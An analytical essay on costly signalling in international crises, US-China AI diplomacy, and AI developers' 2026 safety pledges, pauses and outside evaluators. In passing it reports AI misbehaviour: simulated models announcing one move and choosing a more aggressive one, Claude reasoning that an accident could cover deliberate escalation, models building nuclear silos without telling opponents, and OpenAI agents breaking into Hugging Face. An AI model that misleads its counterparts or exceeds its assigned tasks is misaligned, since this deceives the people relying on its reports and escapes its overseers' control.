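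Crises can also end peacefully by luck. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen recalled that Kennedy put the chance of war in 1962 at between one in three and even. If it was one in three, the same decisions would still have ended peacefully two times out of three, so the peaceful ending is poor evidence that they were safe.

### Whether shows of force calm crises or inflame them

Researchers who coded the moves in 475 crises between states found no support for the classic forms of two long-standing views, that armed signals deter an adversary and that they provoke it into responding in kind.

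Studies of particular signals suggest why some armed crises stopped short of full war. RAND's *Deterring Russia and Iran* reports earlier findings that large deployments from outside a region, and deployments during a crisis, make deterrence more likely to succeed. Its own analysis found no statistically significant effect from brief naval visits or bomber flights, and raised the possibility that they make matters worse. Another RAND study found that American exercises were less closely associated with escalation when they were more predictable and took place farther from Russia. It also found that Russia often reacted after a long delay, which makes it hard for either side to tell which action provoked which response.

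Clear demands matter too. The Stimson Center's *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy* examined more than 100 American attempts at military coercion between 1991 and 2018 and found that vague demands made success less likely. Kennedy made a specific demand, the removal of the missiles. India wanted Pakistan to stop supporting terrorism, which Pakistan denied doing and could not visibly stop in four days.

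A problem with all these comparisons is that governments tend to show force when a crisis is already dangerous. For example, *Understanding Russian Coercive Signaling*, by Charap, Stravers and colleagues, finds that Russia usually sends its most belligerent signals in response to actions by the United States or its allies.

Shows of force can seem to make war more likely even when they reduce the risk in every kind of crisis, if governments use them mostly in dangerous ones. Suppose there are 100 dangerous crises and 100 mild ones. Without a show of force, 50 percent of the dangerous crises and 10 percent of the mild ones end in war. A show of force lowers those chances to 40 and 5 percent. If governments use one in 80 of the dangerous crises and 20 of the mild ones, 33 of those 100 crises end in war, compared with 18 of the other 100.

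Timing may also matter. NSI (2024) suggests that crises may be most volatile at the start, when neither side knows the other's limits or how the other will read its actions. Yet the most dangerous known moments of the 1962 and 2025 crises came late, after both sides had exchanged many signals. By then they knew more about each other's limits, but they also had more forces on alert and less time to check what had happened.

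## Signalling intentions about AI between governments

A government's plans for AI are harder to observe than the movement of ships or troops. American aircraft could watch Soviet ships turn back from Cuba, and satellites could count the Russian units around Ukraine. But a data centre looks the same from above whether its computers are designing medicines or preparing cyberattacks, and one model may be able to help with both. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can also cheaply remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, so an inspector who approved a model couldn't be sure how it would behave a few days later.

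Private companies build the leading AI systems, and they don't always want what their governments want. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, describes a dispute in which the Department of War wanted Anthropic's Claude model without guardrails. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned about mass surveillance at home and weapons that would choose whom to kill. A foreign government trying to judge American intentions has to guess whether the government or the company will prevail.

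Brundage argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that countries and companies urgently need ways to show that their AI work is unthreatening. If they can't, he expects their rivals to cut corners on safety for fear of falling behind.

### Choosing a cost that means something

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) made the case for costly signals in AI policy in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They applied Quek's four mechanisms to AI:

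| Kind of cost | Examples from the CSET report |
|---|---|
| Tied hands | Public policy statements, votes in international bodies, public promises to test models |
| Sunk | Licensing and registration rules for algorithms, large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret, alternative designs for AI-enabled systems |

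Some of these signals would reveal little by themselves. A government that meant to use AI aggressively would also want reliable models, so it might pay for testing facilities and interpretable systems anyway. Accounting for chips looks more promising because it makes a secret programme harder to hide, which hurts an aggressive government more than a restrained one.

The CSET report admits that signalling has drawbacks. Openness can conflict with privacy and security, since a government that lets outsiders examine a model may also show them how to build one. American statements about "democratic AI", which is meant to respect human rights and privacy, can alienate partners who don't share those principles and invite charges of hypocrisy. Companies can also send signals by accident, and may not think about the costs as a government would. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* therefore frames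 the choice as whether to reveal a capability, how to reveal it, and through which channels.

### The fear of a decisive advantage

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a harder case, in which one state may soon become far stronger than the rest. Suppose the United States developed AI that outperformed people at most or all mental work well before anyone else did. Some analysts think this could give it a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to get its way in every sphere of power indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that this is technically possible, because it would also have to make itself nearly safe from retaliation. But a rival that feared for its survival might attack before the advantage arrived, as B does in the earlier example of a rising power.

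It might do so even if the AI belonged to a company. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as an extension of American state power.

They ask how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten its rivals' survival even if it became able to, and they identify two obstacles. The first is what they call the *power-shift problem*. How the United States behaves while other countries can still push back is poor evidence of how it would behave once those countries couldn't. A penalty that looks large now might also look trivial if AI had made the United States much richer. The second is the *type-shift problem*. Signalling models usually assume that a state's type stays the same, but an election can bring in a more aggressive government, and leaders may become more ambitious as dominance comes within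 reach.

### Why spending money fails and a deposit might work

An invented example shows why sunk costs fail here. Suppose a rival will start a preventive war against the United States unless it is reassured, and the war would cost each side 10. An aggressive United States would gain 50 by dominating the rival, and a restrained one would gain nothing. A restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to prevent the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 60, because it would avoid the war and then gain the 50. The aggressive government would accept any sunk cost that the restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from the signal. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the state bears them whatever it does later.

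Now suppose the United States deposits assets worth 60 with a third party and forfeits them if it uses its advantage against the rival. Even an aggressive government would lose 60 to gain 50, so it would leave the advantage unused. Both types would make the deposit, so the rival still wouldn't know which type it faced, but it would no longer need to. This is a pooling equilibrium that keeps the peace by changing the United States' incentives.

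Patell and Guest classify this kind of escrow as a reducible cost. A state recovers the cost by carrying out its threat in Quek's version and by keeping its promise in theirs. The deposit would also distinguish an aggressive government from others in one unusual case. If that government feared losing its lead so much that it would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused, it would refuse to pay.

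In the model, a public promise works as well as a deposit if the penalty for breaking it exceeds 50. Patell and Guest doubt that audience costs could be that large. Voters might not punish a broken promise of restraint, as Yoder also argued, and a dominant state might stop caring what foreigners think.

I think their formal treatment of the type-shift problem is mistaken. They argue that a restrained government's commitment can fail if the government later turns aggressive, even when the penalty was large enough to restrain both types. But a penalty of 60 restrains any government that values dominance at 50, even one that has only recently come to value it that much. The commitment would fail if a later government valued dominance at more than the penalty, say at 80.

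Escrow has practical difficulties too, and Patell and Guest discuss three of them:

- *When to return the deposit.* A state could wait until it got its assets back and then attack. One answer is to keep a large number of AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American users could work on them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word.
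- *How much to deposit.* An amount that Congress would accept might be too small to matter to a country with powerful AI. Patell and Guest suggest assets that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.
- *How to stop the owner taking it back.* A state strong enough to crush its rival might also seize the deposit. If the third party could destroy the assets at the first sign of an attack, the United States would have to strike both targets at once.

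The promise need not be perfect if the rival has other doubts. Suppose that American domination would cost the rival 100 and preventive war would still cost it 10, so it attacks if it puts the chance of being dominated above 10 percent. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 percent chance that Washington would then abuse it. Multiplied together, these give 19 percent, so it attacks. If modest measures cut the last figure to 20 percent, the total falls just below 10 percent and it holds back. (These numbers are also invented.)

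For the near term, Patell and Guest therefore recommend combining several weaker measures, such as regular diplomacy, officials with a record of restraint, and laws that give Congress more say before a first strike. Some of these measures could backfire. For example, new rules for secret AI-derived weapons might suggest that such weapons were on the way.

### Guarantees that a rival cannot check

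A state could instead try to make it impossible to abuse its advantage. It might build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, or that refuse to help attack another country even when their operators ask. Patell and Guest call these *foreclosure guarantees*. A rival that believed them completely would have no reason to fear the state's advantage.

To believe American assurances that advanced AI systems are safe, another government would have to establish that every such system it knew about was safe, and that there were no others. The second is harder, because it might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States to rule out secret data centres. Inspecting the known systems could expose the methods used to build them, a conflict between openness and security that CSET describes.

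A guarantee about one system might also not cover what that system produces. An AI that refused to design weapons could still make a scientific discovery that people used to build them, or help build a successor without the same limits. Developers could try to make each generation pass its limits on to the next, but nobody knows how to do this reliably, and passing them on would also make mistakes in the original limits harder to correct.

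Limits built into computer chips might help, but the technology could take several years to develop. It would be easier to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how a model should behave. Patell and Guest think this would have some value as a signal even if American officials could get around it.

### Letting a machine send the signal

Automation could make a commitment more believable by taking the decision away from people who might change their minds. Sawada and colleagues' proposal, described earlier, would have a law or an algorithm choose a state's signal according to its resolve. They suggest that an automated system could issue warnings that trigger costly measures, or could use up ammunition and equipment without hurting anyone. American federal regulations already describe graduated mobilisation as part of deterrence, though officials still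 decide when to begin it.

Schwartz and Horowitz have used survey experiments to test how people see nuclear threats backed by automation. According to Payne's summary of the evidence in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), such threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. Automation could help a government deter an attack, but it would also make mistakes more dangerous.

For example, suppose a rival tests a border in 10 percent of years and the defender fights half the time, so the risk of war is 5 percent a year. An automatic armed response cuts challenges to 4 percent of years, but each one now leads to war, and false alarms start a war in about another 2 percent of years. The threat is more credible, but the yearly risk of war rises to about 6 percent. Sawada and colleagues avoid part of this danger because their system automates only the signal. A false alarm would waste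 ammunition, unless the rival mistook the activity for preparation for war and attacked.

Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* warns that automatic responses to events such as airspace violations would make escalation harder to control. It also cites research suggesting that national security experts are less willing to forgive a machine's mistake than a person's, partly because they want to punish the rival for delegating lethal decisions.

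Patell and Guest consider using automation for assurances as well. *Active shields* would be weapons that could fire only in response to aggression, and *automatic degradation* would disable important American assets, such as military data centres, if the United States struck first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent, because United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. But an adversary could fake evidence of an American strike to trigger the punishment, or hide its own attack so that the shields stayed locked.

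Leaders may refuse to give up this much control. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian rulers are especially unlikely to give it up, and notes that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch. This agrees with Reiter's finding that states don't automate their commitments.

### What language models announced and what they did

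Defence ministries are exploring AI as an adviser in crises, so it matters whether a model's stated intentions predict its choices. Payne tested this by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model announced a move and privately chose its actual move, from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

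In the simulation, Claude's and GPT-5.2's moves matched their announcements 72 to 75 percent of the time, and Gemini's 50 percent. Claude's moves matched in 84 percent of cases at the lowest levels of escalation, but in only 27 percent at the middle levels. They were more aggressive than announced in 70 percent of cases at the middle levels and 60 percent at the highest. A rival that had learned to trust Claude at the lowest levels would have been badly misled once the conflict escalated, and the simulated rivals did not adapt.

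GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in games without a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it had repeatedly announced stronger action than it took, and on turn 19 it chose a large nuclear campaign. Gemini, citing that record, had predicted a conventional attack. Payne says GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation, but he also reports that it had announced the same level of attack that it chose. One of the simulation's random accidents then turned the campaign into all-out war. Payne's table of this episode counts the accident as a broken announcement. If his figures for how often actions matched announcements do the same, they overstate how often the models misled each other.

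Threats rarely worked in these games. Rivals de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level moves, and no model chose any of the eight listed concessions, even when losing.

The design may explain some of this. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could respond to an announcement before acting, and the instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable. Twenty-one games is also a small sample. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran every game in English and asks whether prompts in other languages would produce more restraint.

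A second simulation, *Age of LLM* (2026), found a similar gap in a strategy game. When a model built a nuclear missile silo, its message to the opponent mentioned anything nuclear only 14 percent of the time, and was placid or about the economy 36 percent of the time. The study does not claim that the models meant to hide the silos, since they may have just failed to mention them. About 28 percent of the final messages from losing models contained threats or boasts.

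These results are a reason not to let a language model run the kind of system Sawada and colleagues propose. Their system works only if the adversary knows in advance which level of resolve each signal indicates, and Claude's announcements meant different things at different levels.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Talks between the United States and China about AI began with little trust. In 2024 a large American delegation went to Switzerland hoping to discuss the danger of losing control of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese side treated the danger as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Beijing naturally saw any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". That November the two governments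 still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The agreement was a useful first step, but neither government could easily check whether the other was keeping it.

The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. It changed its mind in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ slightly. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term, and said the next exchange would take place by November, while Beijing called it the "AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would take place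 in November.

The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose, as the Greek technology site InfoCom noted. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. OpenAI agents have already broken into another company's platform, Hugging Face, during a safety exercise in 2026.

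Suppose an American AI agent shuts down a Chinese hospital. China would have little reason to believe a message that it was an accident, because an attacker would send the same message. Payne's simulation included this problem, since only the side that had an accident knew it was one. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that its own accident could serve as cover for a deliberate escalation. A warning would be more believable if it came before the hospital noticed anything and included the technical details needed to stop the agent, because an attacker who sent it would be giving China the means to stop the attack. But an honest government would have to reveal a weakness in one of its own systems, and Triolo expects that whether the channel survives will depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

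*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes a wider agreement on military systems that use machine learning, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. The current channel is less ambitious. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow, because China still believes it can catch up.

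On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the work had begun with "establishing a new dialogue with China". He described the warning channel as something the governments were still setting up, as did EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) a day later. Bessent also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. This would give each side some idea of the other's precautions, but only for the models the other chose to discuss.

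## AI developers' safety commitments as signals

A government that promises restraint over AI is partly promising how its companies will behave, and those companies struggle to make their own promises believable. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both held back training runs or releases, citing safety. A developer willing to give up part of its lead to avoid a serious risk might do this out of caution, but a careless developer might do it to look careful and could publish the same essay about it afterwards.

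Several audiences want to know which kind of developer they face, and each has different evidence:

| Audience | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | Released models, and what new recruits tell them | Training schedules and unreleased models |
| Governments | Models that companies submit for testing, incidents they report | Most of what happens during training |
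| Staff | Their own team's work | Other teams' work and the executives' reasons |
| Investors | Accounts, and the risks listed in a prospectus | Whether the safety work is any good |
| The public | Products, essays and published reports | What the company left out |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants shared safety standards partly because developers know too little about one another's practices, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has acknowledged that the public's knowledge is limited too. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him as saying of his company's long risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

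Governments can make this worse. In August 2026 the White House reviewed a voluntary framework for evaluating AI models with several developers, then declined to publish it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, called the decision "baffling", according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

### A delay that only a careful developer would choose

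Suppose that a careful developer loses 2 by delaying a model and a careless one loses 5. The careful developer loses less because it would have spent some of the time on safety work anyway. If being seen as careful is worth 4 to either of them, delaying leaves the careful developer with a net gain of 2 and the careless one with a net loss of 1. Only the careful developer delays, so the audience can tell which one is careful. If being seen as careful is worth 6, the careless developer also benefits from delaying, with a net gain of 1, so both delay and the audience can't tell them apart.

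A delay can reveal less just before a company sells shares to the public, or while Congress is considering new laws, because a reputation for caution may be worth more than usual at those times.

A careless developer might also find a way to delay that sacrifices less. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared Anthropic's November announcement on the forum LessWrong, where a reader called Archimedes asked whether the company had finished one round of training and would have turned its computers to other work anyway. If such a fake delay lowered a careless developer's payoff by only 1 and being believed raised it by 4, the developer would gain 3.

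The chance of exposure can remove that gain. Suppose a developer caught faking gets no credit for the delay and loses a further 6. If the chance of exposure is p, faking is worth 4(1 − p) − 1 − 6p, or 3 − 10p, which is negative when p is above 30 percent. A short delay could therefore be informative if someone could check the company's training schedule.

Other readers in the same discussion doubted that Anthropic would fake a pause. One expected a whistleblower to expose the deception. Another thought that Amodei would not sacrifice trust for a minor gain unless superintelligence was only months away. In that case, a company would have the least reason to protect its reputation for honesty, because it would think the present contest was decisive.

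### Promises and pauses in 2026

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a specified level of dangerous ability, the company would have matching safeguards in place or pause. A rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

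After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI announced a two-week halt in August to some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models while it worked on safety and security. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the tasks it was given.

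On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the results. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can enforce the agreement in court. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

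In November OpenAI reached agreements with four outside assessors. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. OpenAI published a statement the same day on keeping people in control of superintelligence.

These commitments can be sorted by the four kinds of cost that Quek distinguished:

| Commitment | Main mechanism | What weakens it as a signal |
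|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy before February 2026 | Tied hands: a public promise to pause | Anthropic could rewrite it, and did |
| The policy since February 2026 | Tied hands, more loosely | Outsiders can't easily measure Anthropic's lead |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Sunk cost: lost training time | They followed incidents that might have forced a pause anyway |
| OpenAI's hold on GPT-6.1 Astra | Installment cost: revenue lost while the hold lasts | OpenAI can lift the hold |
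| White House Accord | Tied hands, weakly | Without a common standard, a breach is hard to identify |
| OpenAI's agreements with assessors | Installment cost, and a greater risk of exposure | The assessors see only part of the company's work |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Sunk cost: lost training time | Only Anthropic knew the original schedule |
| Anthropic's extra security work | Reducible cost: protection against theft recovers some of the expense | A careless company also wants to protect its models |
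| OpenAI's 30 November statement | Mostly cheap talk | It contains no numerical limit, deadline or means of enforcement |

Breaking the Accord may reveal more about a company than signing it. A careless developer had little reason to refuse, since it could largely choose the details of the controls it was committing to. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the White House meeting and did not sign, but that is poor evidence that Microsoft is less careful than the signatories.

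OpenAI's September pause was a real sacrifice. The company says it gave up competitive ground, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), and Greg Brockman, its president, said that it had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive. But a careless company might also stop after a public failure if it expected the government to intervene, because it would lose little by stopping before it was ordered to. The US government had shown in June that it could intervene, when it used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market until the company had improved their security.

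### What six weeks gave up

Anthropic's delay is a better test of voluntary restraint, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. He moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart; six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

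Smaller research projects continue during the pause, and Amodei concedes that they will make up some of the lost time. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees will follow. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied in January.

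Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably given up much of a lead of several months. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of some new advanced models. A company that cared only about this year's revenue would have had reason to release these models.

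The first reason for scepticism is timing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the pause happened, since only the company knew the original date and only the company will decide when the work is good enough. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September call for a slowdown, and two more models on 9 November.

The best evidence that the delay is real comes from this same sceptic. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits and penalties, so it ties a company's hands more tightly than an essay does. The blogger accepts that Anthropic probably did move something.

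The prospectus is weaker evidence of motive. Stolen weights would hurt Anthropic's shareholders as well as the public, so a company with no special concern for safety might also accept a delay to protect the weights. The work on alignment is somewhat better evidence of concern for other people, though customers also want models that follow instructions.

The timing of the essay also supports the sceptics. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised about $81 billion. They rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei published the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If investors reward a delay, a careless company gains more from being believed and has more reason to copy the delay. But the rise is weak evidence that investors rewarded this one, because index funds also had to buy the shares that day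 when MSCI added them to its global indexes.

OpenAI, by contrast, postponed its listing. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Altman said in September that the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better in private. The delay may have been a sacrifice, but it also means OpenAI has not had to describe its risks in a prospectus.

### Rules that would bind competitors

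Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. He also wants a rule that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to improve its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this rule for itself, but it exempts safety and security research and decides which research qualifies.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that protect it from competitors. A company with $81 billion from a share offering can withstand a long wait more easily than one still trying to catch up. But Amodei would apply the rules only to developers at or near the frontier, so Anthropic would be among the first subject to them. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas the argument over AI rules is public.

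Anthropic also privately promoted a draft bill in Congress, which leaked in October. According to Tech Trenches, it would have let the government ask a court to halt a model only if the model posed an immediate danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden some state rules. Six weeks later Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly set minimum standards and that states should be free to go further. An Anthropic official had by then promised to revise the draft, so the company may have changed its mind. But a text written for legislators is closer to what Jervis called an index than an essay written for the public is, so the next version of the bill will be better evidence of Anthropic's position than Amodei's essay.

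Supporting a law can also carry little expected cost. Suppose a bill would cost a careless developer 20 but has only a 10 percent chance of passing, and being believed is worth 4 to the developer. If its support doesn't change the bill's chances, the expected cost of supporting it is at most 2, so the developer will endorse the bill.

In September, Sacks dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". If Anthropic's delay is real, it meets that challenge, though a careless company eager for regulation would also have had reason to meet it.

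*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives a different account of why restraint is useful. It describes a "Race to the Top" in which rivals copy safety practices to compete for staff and customers. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic. If this works, a practice will soon stop distinguishing careful companies from the rest, because all of them will have adopted it, though the public might still be safer. He concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field.

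### Letting outsiders in

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor whose access to a company is similar to that of its staff. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea in September, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes evaluators with offices, access badges and company laptops. Such an evaluator could check when a training run was due to start, which a company cannot prove by publishing an essay.

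OpenAI's four assessors have narrower jobs, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out:

| Assessor | Its task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
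| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment |

OpenAI says they will receive "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on the evaluation. That could include source code, training data and unfinished models. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies have already retreated from the full promise of employee-like access, because they have trade secrets to protect and close supervision is a nuisance. He still thinks the arrangements are useful.

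An evaluator working inside an AI company can produce specific findings, but the company can still withhold evidence from the public. METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from August to October. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed most of the increase to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Before publication, Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

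The finding embarrassed Anthropic, which was calling for a slowdown, and headlines such as ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) highlighted the contrast. That is some evidence of METR's independence. But Anthropic also had reasons to welcome the finding, because it supported Amodei's argument that AI had begun to speed up its own development and needed a legal limit. At that pace, a six-week delay forgoes about as much progress on such tasks as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

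Kydd's argument about mediators applies to evaluators. An evaluator that hopes for another contract may hesitate to criticise, so the public learns less from its approval. Approval from a group known to favour slower development would be more convincing, if the group had seen the evidence itself.

Even a well-informed evaluator may be unable to change what a company does. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants common standards of measurement, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the problems evaluators find.

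### How companies kept earlier pledges

The Accord followed an earlier set of voluntary promises at the White House. Fifteen companies signed that set in 2023, and Apple joined them the following July, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies against a detailed checklist based on the eight commitments, giving credit for publicly disclosed behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

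A zero means that Wang and her colleagues found no public evidence, so a company could do the work without disclosing it and still score zero. Security scores may understate companies' work the most, because publishing detailed descriptions of defences can help attackers. The scores are therefore a better guide to what the public could verify than to what companies did. OpenAI ranked first, but the loss of control at Hugging Face still happened a year later.

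After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twelve companies published frameworks for managing severe risks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) assessed the quality of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The companies scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices already present in the twelve frameworks would have scored 52 percent.

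A vague safety policy is a poor signal because outsiders can't tell when the company has broken it. This is true even though the high standards of industries such as nuclear power may not suit a technology that changes every few months, and a company can behave better than its written policy.

### Rules that a company can rewrite

An if-then safety policy resembles the signalling rule that Sawada and colleagues propose for states, in which a government fixes what it will do before it learns how much it cares about a dispute. They did not write about AI companies, so the comparison is an inference. A developer adopts thresholds before it knows how dangerous its next model will be. If it could not cheat or change the policy, outsiders could infer that a model had crossed a threshold if the developer paused, and that it had not if training continued.

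As with states, a signal that requires little sacrifice, such as a short public notice, would then be enough. The pause would still help prevent harm, but developers would no longer need it as a signal.

Real policies fall short of this in two ways. The developer usually runs the tests that decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it can misjudge or misreport the result. It can also change the policy. Suppose that a developer would lose 10 by pausing, 12 by openly breaking its promise, and 3 by rewriting the promise beforehand. It will rewrite the promise. However strongly the original text was worded, it would hold the developer to a pause only if pausing lost it less than 3.

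Anthropic had a serious argument for rewriting its pledge. If a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may reach the most powerful systems first. One LessWrong commenter gave the example of a company that puts the chance of a good outcome at roughly 80 percent if it leads, but only 60 percent if another company does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. But every developer can believe that the outcome would be better if it led, and a careless one can claim to believe it.

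In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI returns to the if-then form, calling for developers to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each new level of capability. It suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and promises to publish its own progress. Publishing could give rivals useful information, so the promise carries some risk for OpenAI. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that developers calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare.

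Nobody outside these companies clearly has the power to stop them from rewriting their policies. In *Our principles*, OpenAI reserves the right to change its principles and promises only to be open about when, how and why. Under the version of Anthropic's policy in force before the rewrite, the board approved changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. Anthropic still dropped the pledge, though the trustees may have agreed with that decision.

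Outside pressure has worked on the larger question of who controls an AI developer. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit parent would keep control of the business, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have legal powers over charities and companies in their states. No official had comparable power over the text of a voluntary safety policy.

### When breaking a promise breaks the law

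California has since given developers' written policies some legal force. Since January 2026, SB 53, its law on advanced AI, has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including materially false statements about compliance.

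Under SB 53, a company can still rewrite its framework, but it must do so publicly. It may also keep its most ambitious promises out of the enforceable document. Thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate SB 53 compliance framework alongside its scaling policy, and he worries that companies will write one document to satisfy the law and another for their own use.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small for companies that can raise tens of billions. The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if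 that is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

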